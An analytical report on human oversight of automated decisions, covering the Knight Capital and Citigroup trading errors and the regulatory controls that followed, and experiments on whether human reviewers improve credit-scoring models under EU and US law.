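Knight was capable of better controls. One of its trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits, and some other groups had written procedures for installing code. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data to quote prices in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders for other reasons.

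The SEC fined Knight $12 million, less than 3% of what the firm had already lost. It also censured Knight and made it hire an independent consultant to examine its controls. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule. It brought the case against the firm alone, so neither the chief executive nor the technician paid anything to the SEC. By the time of the fine, Knight's parent company had combined with another trading firm, GETCO.

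### The European rules

The European Union has more detailed rules. MiFID II, its main law on investment firms and trading, has applied since January 2018. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known in the industry as RTS 6, sets out what firms that trade by algorithm must do. The United Kingdom kept a version of it after leaving the EU. Several RTS 6 requirements address the kinds of failures that occurred at Knight.

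| At Knight | Under RTS 6 |
|---|---|
| Nobody checked the installation | A designated person reviews each material change, and the firm records who made and approved it |
| Power Peg repeated orders without limit | After a set number of repeated executions, the system switches off until a designated employee re-enables it |
| The risk screen gave no alerts | Real-time alerts appear within five seconds |
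| The risk screen lagged in heavy trading | The firm tests its systems at twice the highest volume of the past six months |
| Staff could not trace the positions | The firm can identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind every order |
| Staff had no guidance on disconnecting | The firm has arrangements for shutting down an algorithm |

RTS 6 also requires firms to have a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at every venue. This would not have been enough at Knight, where millions of orders had already become trades and the router kept producing new ones. Knight also needed to shut down the router. RTS 6 covers shutdowns separately, under business continuity, and requires that they not cause disorderly trading. That risk looks small in Knight's case, since SMARS handled only about 1% of US share trading.

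The five-second alert shows why a person with a kill switch is a weaker safeguard than an automatic limit. At Knight's average pace, five seconds meant about 7,400 trades and $12 million of new positions before anyone had seen the alert. The limit on repeated executions does not depend on a person reacting, and it would probably have done the most to contain Power Peg.

RTS 6 spreads responsibility among more people than the US rule does. A person designated by senior management must authorise each new algorithm. The trader in charge of it and an independent risk function must monitor it in real time. Compliance staff must understand in general terms how the algorithms work and be in contact with whoever can use the kill switch. Risk and compliance staff must have the authority to challenge the traders. Once a year the risk function assesses the firm's systems, governance and compliance and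 writes a validation report. The firm's internal auditors, if it has any, check the report, and senior management approves it. Unlike the US rule, RTS 6 does not require a personal certificate from the chief executive.

### How well firms comply, and what changes with AI

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK markets, examined ten firms that trade with their own money. Its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) found that all ten had adequate checks on orders before they were sent. Many ran the checks on an internal server, so an order that broke a limit could not leave the firm. Yearly self-assessments had also improved since a 2018 review.

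The FCA found weaknesses in the work that supported the controls. Some firms lacked written procedures for putting algorithms into use, often with no one clearly responsible for important steps, which was also part of the problem at Knight. Some tested against too few market conditions. At others, compliance staff knew too little about the algorithms to challenge the traders. Firms that bought their algorithms relied on the supplier's simulations. The sample of ten firms was small, and the FCA judged them partly from their own documents.

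According to Grant Thornton's *Your guide to this week in regulation* (2026), the FCA's latest review of wholesale banks again found weak testing of trading algorithms at individual firms. Firms in UK wholesale markets reported 170 operational incidents of all kinds in 2025, and third parties were the root cause of 26% of them, according to CMS's *FCA outlines Regulatory Priorities for Wholesale Markets, and announces new initiatives* (2026).

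The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) coordinated a similar exercise across the EU in 2024, after a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets. It found that most firms had pre-trade checks but that their practices were "often divergent and not always robust". ESMA responded with non-binding guidance, the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). In it, ESMA asks firms to check the cumulative size of child orders against the parent order, so that a program caught in a loop cannot keep trading as Knight's did.

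RTS 6 does not mention AI, but ESMA applies it to AI. The rules apply even when a person approves each order, if an algorithm has chosen the price, timing or quantity. A firm that buys its algorithm "remains fully and solely responsible" for compliance. ESMA also wants supervisors to look at how firms cover AI in their yearly self-assessments. Compliance staff need a general understanding of the algorithms, and ESMA takes this to mean that the firm must be able to explain how AI affects their decisions.

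Testing is harder to adapt to machine learning. RTS 6 requires new tests after a substantial change, and ESMA suggests that firms consider retesting when they retrain a machine-learning model. But some models change a little at a time. If a firm recalibrates a model every week and the average order grows by 3% each time, no single change looks substantial, yet orders are about 80% larger after 20 weeks. ESMA tells firms to manage this risk but doesn't say how much drift should lead to a new test. Fixed limits on order size and total exposure help because they work the same way however the model has changed.

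The EU's separate AI Act adds little for now. According to Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence* (2026), the Act does not list trading as a high-risk use, though the EU reviews the list every year.

### Does certification improve controls?

Knight's case casts doubt on the value of the chief executive's certificate. The certificate stated that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, when it should have stated that the controls did comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting mistake. The chief executive had relied on a report in which eight senior employees gave their own certifications, with a similar mistake, and all of them believed that Knight was complying.

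Knight's compliance department had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, so nobody higher up learned which controls were missing. Better wording in the certificate would not have helped. The chief executive knew before signing that the written description of the controls was unfinished, which was a reason to ask more questions. A more demanding executive might have delayed the certificate.

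Knight's certificate hardly even served to assign blame after the accident, which critics usually say is the main use of such certificates. The SEC treated its faulty wording as one more violation by the firm and penalised no individual. The eight supporting signatures may even have protected the chief executive, who could cite them as evidence of relying on colleagues in good faith. The duty to document controls and reviews was more useful to the SEC, which could compare Knight's records with what the rule required.

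Knight's failure alone is limited evidence against the rule, which had been in force for about a year. Any accidents it prevented at other brokers would have gone unnoticed. But FINRA's *Market Access* records that the industry body, which supervises US brokers, was still finding insufficient controls about a decade later. Fear of losses isn't enough to ensure adequate controls either. Knight stood to lose 38 times more from the accident than from the fine, yet it had not connected a $2 million limit to its router. The main problem seems to have been that its managers didn't understand the danger, rather than that they lacked a motive to prevent it.

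A signature probably does more good when it covers something specific. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) reports that the regulator sometimes asks a firm for an attestation, a formal confirmation that it has dealt with a particular problem, and did so with two of the ten firms in its review. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* asks brokers whether they test their controls and how they use the results for the chief executive's certificate. If Knight had run a looping order through a test copy of SMARS and timed how long the system took to stop, the chief executive would have learned before signing anything that it did not stop.

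## Citigroup's mistaken order in 2022

On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell European shares worth $58 million but created an order for $444 billion. Automatic limits blocked more than half of it, and the trader approved the rest. Citigroup sold about $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order 14 minutes later. Unlike Knight's staff, who had ignored emails that nobody had told them to read, the trader had to dismiss a list of 711 warnings before the order could go ahead.

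Two UK regulators investigated the order. One was the FCA, whose *Final Notice* (2024) describes it minute by minute. The other was the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and large investment firms. Its *Final Notice* (2024) also covers Citigroup's trading controls in the four years before the order.

### How $58 million became $444 billion

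A client had asked to sell futures on the MSCI World Index, which tracks shares in many countries. The trade would leave Citigroup exposed to a fall in those shares, so its trader set out to sell a basket of European shares as a partial hedge. A spreadsheet tool for building such baskets was unavailable, and the trader typed the order directly into PTE, the desk's order system.

PTE had one field for the basket's value in dollars and another for the number of units of the index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth nearly $7,700, so the entry created a basket of about $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks in 13 countries.

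The trader did check the total, but in a field that multiplied the number of units by the index's last closing price. The price feed was down, so PTE used −1 in place of the missing price, and the field showed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and carried on. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct value.

### The 711 warnings

PTE had two kinds of limit. It blocked any order that broke a hard limit, whatever the trader did. If an order broke a soft limit, PTE issued a warning that the trader could override.

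At 8:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, 65 of them for hard limits. It showed 18 lines at a time, so reading them all would have meant scrolling through 40 screens. The trader could cancel the whole basket or override all the soft warnings at once, and overrode them without reading the full list.

The most useful warning was at the bottom. The basket had exceeded a soft limit of $100 million on total value, but the software couldn't calculate the total without the missing index price. The message read, "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found," where "Wave notional" means the value of the whole basket. The same broken price feed had disabled both the trader's own check and the warning that should have caught the mistake.

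The trader then had to give final confirmation in a second pop-up. It was short and showed the correct value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, but the trader clicked OK. A shorter list of warnings might therefore not have been enough to stop the order.

One likely reason is alert fatigue, in which people who see many unimportant warnings stop reading them. The Prudential Regulation Authority describes an earlier case on the same desk. In November 2020 a trader closed a PTE pop-up about price limits that was a sign of a faulty software update, and Citigroup made a small loss. The trader said the pop-up appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. In August 2020 Citigroup's internal auditors had reported that nobody was monitoring whether overrides of soft limits in PTE were appropriate. The firm therefore had little way of knowing which warnings traders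 had learned to ignore.

### Which limits worked

Several automatic controls reduced the order on its way to the market:

| Stage | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader created the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard limits in PTE stopped some orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected others | 7 | $7 billion |
| The rest reached the trading algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
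| Controls suspended most of these after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |

The seven rejections owed more to luck than to design, because they came from missing data and markets closed for the holiday.

The hard limits in PTE blocked any order in a single stock for more than $2 billion or 200 million shares. The average order in the mistaken basket was about $1.3 billion, so the limits blocked only the largest orders. The average order in the basket the trader intended would have been about $166,000.

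Two other hard limits would each have stopped the entire basket. Citigroup already used both, but not for this desk's orders to the algorithm. One capped the total value of a basket, and the New York desk had had it since May 2013. The other compared an order with the number of that company's shares that normally trade in a day. It applied in London only to orders that bypassed the algorithm. Citigroup changed its limits within two weeks:

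| Limit | On 2 May 2022 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a basket | None in London, $4 billion in New York | $4 billion |
| Value of an order in one share | $2 billion | $250 million |
| Order as a share of average daily volume | None for orders to the algorithm | 95% |
| Price move that suspends trading in a share | 15% | 5% |

The basket limit matters even with the tighter limit on single orders, because a basket of 349 orders, each just under $250 million, would total about $87 billion.

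### The effect on the market

The algorithm divided each order into slices to sell through the day, following the usual pattern of trading volume. This was safer than the fund company's algorithm in 2010, which sold faster whenever other people traded more. But the orders were far too large. Each would have broken the 95% limit, so each was for close to a normal day's trading in that share or more. On average, the algorithm sold $58 million, the whole amount intended, every 35 seconds. London was also closed for a public holiday, which left fewer buyers than usual.

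An index of European shares outside the UK dropped within five minutes to just over 4% below its previous close. The main Swedish index fell 7.9% and the Belgian one more than 5%, according to *One Citi trader’s bungled inputting error sparked a flash crash in European shares* (Mellor, 2022). BloombergQuint's *Citi’s Painful Flash Crash Highlights Risks From Algo Trades* reported that trading on Nasdaq's Nordic exchanges was about five times the average during those minutes. Prices soon recovered much of the loss. The Swedish index was down only 1.2% about an hour and a half after the trader cancelled the order, according to Cyprus Mail's *Brief crash hits European stocks in holiday thinned trading* (2022).

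The UK regulators wrote only that the sales "coincided" with the falls. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, said the orders had caused a market disruption, according to Markets Media's *German regulator fines Citi for fat finger trades*. The timing supports BaFin's view, though other investors may have added to the falls by selling as prices dropped.

### Who was watching

Citigroup had two teams whose job included watching for such problems, but neither stopped the order. The first was understaffed, with one post vacant for a year. Because of planned leave, it handed its work to another desk at 8:48 that morning, six minutes before the trader entered the order. The covering desk normally monitored clients' orders. Within seconds of the order's arrival, its screen showed 284 alerts, one for each order above $25 million, all traceable to a single trader. Staff there didn't pass them on.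 They were answering clients' questions about the falling market, calling other trading desks and searching the news for the cause.

The second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. It got no reply and followed up four hours later.

The trader found the mistake by chance at 9:07, while checking that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade correctly. The risk screen should have shown about $1.1 billion of long exposure, which gains value when shares rise. Instead it showed $800 million of short exposure, and the figure was growing fast. The trader canceled the order at 9:10:30, after several attempts. If the selling was steady, about a quarter of it happened after the trader first saw that something was wrong.

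### Whom the regulators held responsible

Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades. In May 2024 the FCA fined its London firm £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. BaFin fined the German firm, Citigroup Global Markets Europe, a further €13 million, holding that it was still responsible for its trading system even though it had outsourced its monitoring to London. Together the fines came to about $92 million, nearly twice the trading loss, whereas Knight's fine had been less than 3% of what it lost.

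Regulators imposed all three fines on firms. The Prudential Regulation Authority calls the trader's error the immediate cause, but the criticism in both UK notices concerns the missing limits, the design of the pop-up and the monitoring. Citigroup put the trader on leave, according to American Banker's *Citigroup’s fat-finger trade seen costing bank more than $50 million*.

The FCA based its fine on the revenue that desks using PTE had earned since May 2013, when New York got its basket limit, because it saw the lack of that limit in London as the core of the case. Under this method, a firm pays more for each year it delays adopting a known safeguard. The PRA stressed that it had repeatedly criticised Citigroup's controls. In November 2020 it had specifically mentioned that there were too few preventive checks before trades.

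### When a warning should become a block

A warning leaves the decision with the person who may have just made the mistake. A hard block takes the decision away from them, but it also stops unusual orders that are correct, which can be expensive.

An exchange's limit on order size contributed to a loss at Citigroup in May 2018. A client was moving its holdings from another bank, which required Citigroup to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares of a company at the closing price. The exchange rejected the purchase because it exceeded the limit of €20 million per order. Staff split the purchase in two, but only the first part, for 2 million shares, reached the closing auction in time. They did not see until later that the exchange had also rejected the matching sale. Citigroup therefore bought 2 million shares without selling any, which pushed up the price, and it lost $2.7 million when the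 price fell back the next morning. The client's order was legitimate and would have left Citigroup with no net position. Rejecting it did harm because staff had to rebuild the trade in a hurry with software that did not link the purchase to the sale.

These two incidents allow a rough comparison. If blocking a correct order always costs $2.7 million, letting a mistaken one through costs $48 million, and traders override every warning, then blocks save money when more than about one in 19 of the orders they stop is a mistake. Most wrongly blocked orders probably cost much less than $2.7 million, since someone can check and release them. At $10,000 each, blocks would save money if more than about one in 4,800 of the stopped orders were a mistake. Including other investors' losses would strengthen the case for blocks, while including the mistakes that traders correct after a warning would weaken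 it.

The right kind of limit therefore depends on how often real orders reach it. The client's trade that morning was worth over $1 billion, so a hard limit of $100 million on baskets would have interrupted ordinary business. A hard limit of $4 billion would probably block few genuine baskets, but it is 69 times what the trader meant to sell. An extra zero would have made a basket of $580 million, which only a warning could have caught.

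The EU's guidance now takes much the same approach. ESMA requires hard blocks and strongly recommends soft ones at lower levels. Traders may not override a hard block, even with someone else's consent, without a thorough review of the limit, and they may not split an order to get round it. ESMA suggests that dismissing a soft block should require an active step, such as entering the order again. Several soft blocks together should alert the monitoring staff.

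Making Citigroup's trader enter the order again might not have caught the error, because the trader might well have typed 58 million into the units field a second time. If PTE had instead required the basket's value in dollars and compared it with its own total, the check would have shown a mismatch between $58 million and $444 billion. PTE could also have rejected any basket whose value it could not calculate, but a failed price feed would then have stopped every urgent hedge on the desk.

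Waiting for approval can also lose money. If a bank needs to sell $5 billion of shares to hedge a real trade, and the market falls 1% while risk staff review the limit, the bank loses $50 million, slightly more than Citigroup lost on its mistaken order. This puts pressure on firms to loosen their limits in turbulent markets. Citigroup raised its limit on price moves from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices jump, and did not review it again until after the 2022 mistake. On the day of the mistake, the 15% limit suspended only eight orders. Hard blocks depend on the people who maintain them, and the FCA found in its 2025 review that some trading firms had not clearly defined who was responsible for theirs.

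The case is limited evidence about human oversight in general. A person made the original error, and the algorithm carried out the instruction it received. The trader who approved the order had also entered it, and had just seen a false figure that seemed to confirm it. A colleague who had not entered the order might have stopped on seeing $196 billion in the final pop-up. The two monitoring teams were independent of the trader, but one had handed its work to a desk that didn't normally do it, and the other saw 8 of the 234 alerts. Experiments in lending, where people review recommendations they did not make, are a better test of independent review.

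## Human review of automated lending decisions

Lenders usually have time for a person to review a loan application, whereas trading orders often must be handled too quickly for that. EU law gives many applicants the right to have a person review an automated refusal, and US law entitles them to the reasons for it. Experiments suggest that reviewers improve on a model's decisions when they have information it lacks, but often make those decisions worse when they don't.

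### From application to decision

A credit-scoring model learns from past loans which kinds of borrower repaid. It uses facts about a new applicant, such as income, debts and missed payments, to estimate the chance of default, or failure to repay. The lender compares this chance with a cut-off. Suppose the lender earns €1,000 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses €4,000 on one that defaults. At a 20% chance of default, the expected profit is 0.8 × €1,000 − 0.2 × €4,000, which is zero. The lender should therefore approve applicants below 20% and refuse those above.

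Some models also set the amount of credit. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) describe Credit2B, a platform that helps suppliers decide how much credit to give their business customers. Its neural network predicts whether a customer will pay on time and converts the prediction into a score from 0 to 100. The platform calculates the most the supplier could tolerate lending, based on the volume of trade, and reduces that maximum according to the score. If the reduction were proportional, a customer with a maximum of $50,000 and a score of 70 would get a limit of $35,000.

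People choose a lending model's cut-off before any application arrives. They can then review all of its recommendations, only the unclear ones, or only those that applicants complain about. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese small-business lender that reviews all of them. Its model uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend approval or refusal, an amount, an interest rate and a term. A loan officer then interviews the applicant online for about half an hour, makes the final decision and records the reasons. Review on this scale is expensive but feasible. The average officer approved 792 loans in 2024, and the interviews for those loans took about 400 hours, or ten working weeks.

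### The right to a human decision in the EU

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. One example in the GDPR's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A lender may still automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, EU or national law authorises it, or the applicant explicitly consents. When the lender relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the applicant obtain human intervention, put their case and contest the decision.

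The word "solely" left room for argument. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, calculates scores but does not grant loans. Banks that use its scores to decide on loans could say that a member of staff had made each decision. After a lender refused a loan to an applicant known in court as OQ, OQ asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weights secret. The regional data protection authority declined to act, and OQ sued.

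On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* that calculating a score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The ruling was the Court's first interpretation of Article 22 of the GDPR, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023).

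The ruling puts duties under Article 22 on the credit agency as well as the lender, as Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*. A decision is still automated if a bank employee simply approves whatever the score suggests. But the Court did not specify how often a bank must follow the score to be drawing "strongly" on it. A bank that refuses 99 out of 100 applicants with low scores clearly meets the test, but one that refuses 60 may not. Banks therefore have a reason to show that their staff sometimes depart from the score, whether or not doing so improves their decisions.

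The Court left the German judges to decide whether national law allowed SCHUFA's scoring. Germany had passed a provision for this purpose in 2017, but its courts doubted that the provision complied with EU law, according to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. In February 2025, in a case about a refused mobile phone contract, the Court of Justice ruled that people are entitled to an explanation of how an automated system actually used their data, and that a complicated formula is not enough.

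### The AI Act and its new date

Under the EU's AI Act, systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores are high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Article 14 requires the maker of such a system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Under Article 26, a lender that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires a person to approve each loan, so it may be enough for people to monitor the system and intervene when needed.

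These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, because the EU postponed them in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and both articles of the Act are in those sections. In December 2026, a lender therefore has to comply with Article 22 of the GDPR but not yet with Article 14 of the AI Act.

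Consumers can get a review without waiting for the AI Act. Under the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which EU countries were due to apply from 20 November 2026, a lender that uses automated processing of personal data to assess an applicant must explain the assessment on request. The applicant can also put their case to a person and ask for a review of the decision. The directive does not limit these rights to solely automated assessments, so a lender cannot avoid its duties by involving an employee at some stage.

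### Reasons for refusal in the United States

US law gives a refused applicant the right to reasons but no general right to a human reviewer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, a lender normally has 30 days to respond to a completed application. If it refuses, it must send an adverse-action notice that gives the specific main reasons or explains how to ask for them. The Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to disclose any credit score it used and the key factors that lowered the score.

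The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces these laws against many lenders, said in guidance on AI in 2022 and 2023 that lenders must send specific notices even when they use complex models. A lender that cuts someone's credit limit because of their spending, for example, probably has to say which spending counted against them. The duty to send notices is still in force, and the Bureau cannot abolish it because it comes from an act of Congress, though the Bureau can change its guidance. The Bureau's November 2025 proposal to narrow the rules on credit discrimination did not include changes to the notice requirements.

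In the US, a notice giving the reasons for a refusal can help an applicant spot a debt that belongs to someone else, but the lender has no general duty to reconsider. A European applicant may reach a human reviewer who doesn't know why the model refused the loan. Accountability works better when applicants get both reasons and human review, because a reviewer who can see the reasons can check them. The US rule also discourages lenders from using models they cannot explain, so they may end up using somewhat less accurate ones.

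### Lenders who could overrule the model

Costello and colleagues ran one of the largest experiments on human discretion in lending. It covered 428 suppliers on Credit2B that sold to businesses on credit, and nearly 500,000 of their customers. On 30 November 2018, a randomly chosen half of the suppliers got a slider that let them raise or lower the model's credit limits, while the other half saw only the model's figure.

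Suppliers with the slider increased their departures from the model's limits by 18% more than those without it. They made many small cuts and fewer large increases, and did not lend measurably more in total. Over the next two months, defaults in their portfolios fell by 13% more than in the other group.

The benefit came almost entirely from private companies with no social media accounts. The two groups did equally well with listed companies and with private ones that used social media. The suppliers' own dealings with a customer seem to have helped only where the model had little information. The slider made payment performance worse among customers that many suppliers were competing for. Orders also grew 68% more for suppliers with the slider, so they may have knowingly accepted more risk to win business.

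The test lasted only two months and counted even slightly late payment as default. The researchers did not register their comparisons between types of customer in advance, and one researcher sat on the platform's advisory board. Suppliers in both groups could already depart from the model to some extent, so the experiment measured the effect of more discretion rather than the effect of having any.

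Chen and colleagues studied 18,490 loans that 24 officers at the Chinese lender approved in 2024. The company had fully automated its decisions in 2021 but brought officers back in 2023 because it wanted a broader range of clients and a new cap on interest rates had made it harder to charge risky borrowers enough to cover losses. The average profit per loan was 13,153 yuan with the officers' decisions, compared with an estimated 12,109 yuan if the lender had followed the model. The officers still lowered the value of about 43% of the loans.

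The estimate of what the model would have earned is the weak point. On average the officers lent 27% more than the model recommended, at lower interest and for longer. Chen and colleagues had to assume that borrowers would have been equally likely to default on the model's terms. They also had no data on applicants whom the officers had turned down. Their comparisons between officers' decisions are more convincing than the average gain:

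| What the officers' decisions involved | Difference in profit, as a share of the amount lent |
|---|---|
| Information the model lacked, such as a family's promise of support | 0.2 to 0.5% higher |
| Divided loyalties, such as a borrower from the officer's home town | 0.6 to 1% lower |
| Distrust of the model, or fatigue at busy times | 0.2 to 1.5% lower |

In July 2024 the lender began to judge officers on the quality of their loans as well as the number. Officers' conflicts of interest then did less harm, and officers made better use of what they learned in interviews, but distrust and fatigue did more harm. Holding officers accountable for results improved their motives but did not reduce their fatigue, and it may have encouraged some to trust their own judgement too much.

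*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in US car lending. Loans assessed by an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit and had 6.8% lower default rates than loans that people assessed in its place. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people did worse on riskier and more complex ones. This seems to conflict with the results from Credit2B, where people helped with obscure borrowers. The results probably differ because a person may know facts that are missing from an obscure borrower's file, but can't weigh all the facts in a complex one.

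Showing reviewers the model's reasons may help them choose when to disagree. In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) varied how much information evaluators had about loan applicants and whether they saw the algorithm's rationale. People and the algorithm together did better than either alone. Lu, in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), attributes the gain to a fairly small number of corrections. Evaluators who disagreed too often made the results worse. Seeing the rationale did not make evaluators disagree much more often, but it helped them notice when the algorithm's reasons contradicted each other. They approved applicants it had wrongly refused, without approving significantly more bad loans.

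Explanations don't always have this effect. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) cites several experiments in which explanations made people more likely to accept a model's output whether or not it was correct. *The Power of Disagreement* may have had a better result because its evaluators could compare the explanation with the application.

### Whether reviewers prevent discrimination

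The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight stops a biased model from discriminating. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023, about half from banking and half from human resources.

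The borrowers were members of the public who had earlier played a game in which each received a loan worth €4.30, which tripled in value, and decided how much to repay. The bankers later saw 12 pairs of these borrowers and chose one from each pair to lend to. They earned whatever one of their chosen borrowers had repaid. Some bankers decided alone, while others had advice from a "generic" AI, which used gender and nationality and whose recommendations favoured men and Germans, or from a "fair" AI, which used neither. The researchers told them which kind they had. The human resources staff made similar choices about whom to hire.

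Participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. Without AI, they slightly favoured women. The generic AI turned this into a bias against women and also produced a bias against Italians. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias, since participants still tended to prefer people from their own country.

Participants often went against the AI's advice. Even when it rated one applicant two grades higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following its advice. They still absorbed some of its bias. Article 14 warns overseers about relying too much on AI, but these professionals also relied on it too little, ignoring much of its good advice.

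In this experiment, the fair banking model was less accurate than the generic one (84.5% versus 91.7%), although the researchers did not check either figure on a separate set of borrowers. The setting was also artificial, because the bankers never spoke to an applicant and risked only a few euros. Working for a real employer might make them more or less careful. In interviews afterwards, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

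### When review improves the total

Whether review helps depends on how often the model is wrong as well as on the skill of the reviewers. Suppose reviewers overturn 40% of a model's wrong decisions and 4% of its correct ones. They are ten times as likely to overturn an error as a correct decision, which sounds good. The results for 1,000 applications are:

| Model's errors | Errors corrected | Correct decisions overturned | Net change in correct decisions |
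|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80 | 32 | +48 |
| 100 | 40 | 36 | +4 |
| 50 | 20 | 38 | −18 |
| 20 | 8 | 39 | −31 |

Review reduces the number of errors when *a* × *e* is greater than *b* × (1 − *e*), where *e* is the model's error rate, *a* is the share of its errors that reviewers overturn, and *b* is the share of its correct decisions that they overturn. This requires *e* to be greater than *b* / (*a* + *b*), which is 9.1% here. If the model improves and its error rate falls below that level, the same reviewers add more errors than they correct. With a model that is wrong 2% of the time and *a* unchanged, reviewers would add errors overall if they overturned more than about 0.8% of its correct decisions.

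A bad loan costs the lender more than a wrongful refusal, but a simple error count weights them equally. Suppose reviewers overturn 40 refusals, and 30 of those applicants repay while 10 default. The number of correct decisions rises by 20. But with the earlier figures of €1,000 earned on a good loan and €4,000 lost on a bad one, the lender gains €30,000 and loses €40,000. It breaks even only if four in five of these applicants repay. Someone who cares mainly about applicants might still prefer the reviewers' decisions, since 30 people got loans they could afford.

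Lenders seldom know their own values of *a* and *b*, because when a reviewer upholds a refusal, nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid. A lender could find out by approving a small random sample of applicants it would normally refuse and accepting the losses. Without such a test, it can count how often its reviewers disagree with the model, but not how often they are right to do so.

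### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, a technology policy scholar at the University of Michigan, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies, many of which allow officials to use a risky algorithm as long as a person supervises it. Green objects that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect, because they are poor at telling good recommendations from bad ones. The oversight then gives little protection but makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable. It also shifts blame from those who chose the algorithm to the employee who failed to catch its mistake.

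Green's own experiments support part of this. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes one by Green and Yiling Chen in which participants read the files of criminal defendants with or without an algorithm's risk score. In some conditions the score widened the racial disparity in their decisions. In a later experiment, Green and Chen asked 2,140 people without professional training to make simulated decisions about bail and government home-improvement loans. Seeing a risk score made participants more cautious about lending, which reduced the aid they gave by 8.3%. The participants weren't loan officers, so this is weaker evidence about banks.

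Real decision-makers have not done much better in some settings. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than an algorithm when they overrode its recommendations on bail, while the other 10% did better.

Green's claim about human ability is too broad for lending, since the suppliers on Credit2B and the evaluators in *The Power of Disagreement* improved on a model in experiments. But Green's main proposal does not depend on people always failing. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green wants it to justify using the algorithm at all and to show with evidence that people can perform the planned oversight. Banks could reasonably be held to the same standard, in addition to testing the model itself. SCHUFA's case also supports the worry about blame, since the person who signs a refusal at the bank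 may know less about the score than anyone at SCHUFA.

### Better training

One reply to Green is that reviewers fail because they haven't been trained. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions were right. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends both, along with continuous monitoring of results. However, the experiment didn't test whether training works.

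Lenders get feedback slowly because a loan can take months or years to go bad. It's also hard to tell a skilled reviewer from a lucky one. Suppose an officer overrides the model 20 times a year and each override is no better than a coin toss. The officer will still be right at least 12 times in about one year out of four. A lender that promoted officers with such records would often be rewarding chance. The lender could pool several years of decisions, but the model may change in that time.

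### Review of selected cases

A lender can also send people only the cases in which the model is most likely to be wrong. If 60 of the 100 errors in the 1,000 applications fall among 200 unclear cases, the same reviewers would correct 24 of them and overturn about 6 correct decisions, for a net gain of 18. Reviewing all 1,000 applications gained only 4, because the reviewers introduced more errors than they corrected in the other 800. Reviewing only the 200 unclear cases also takes a fifth of the time.

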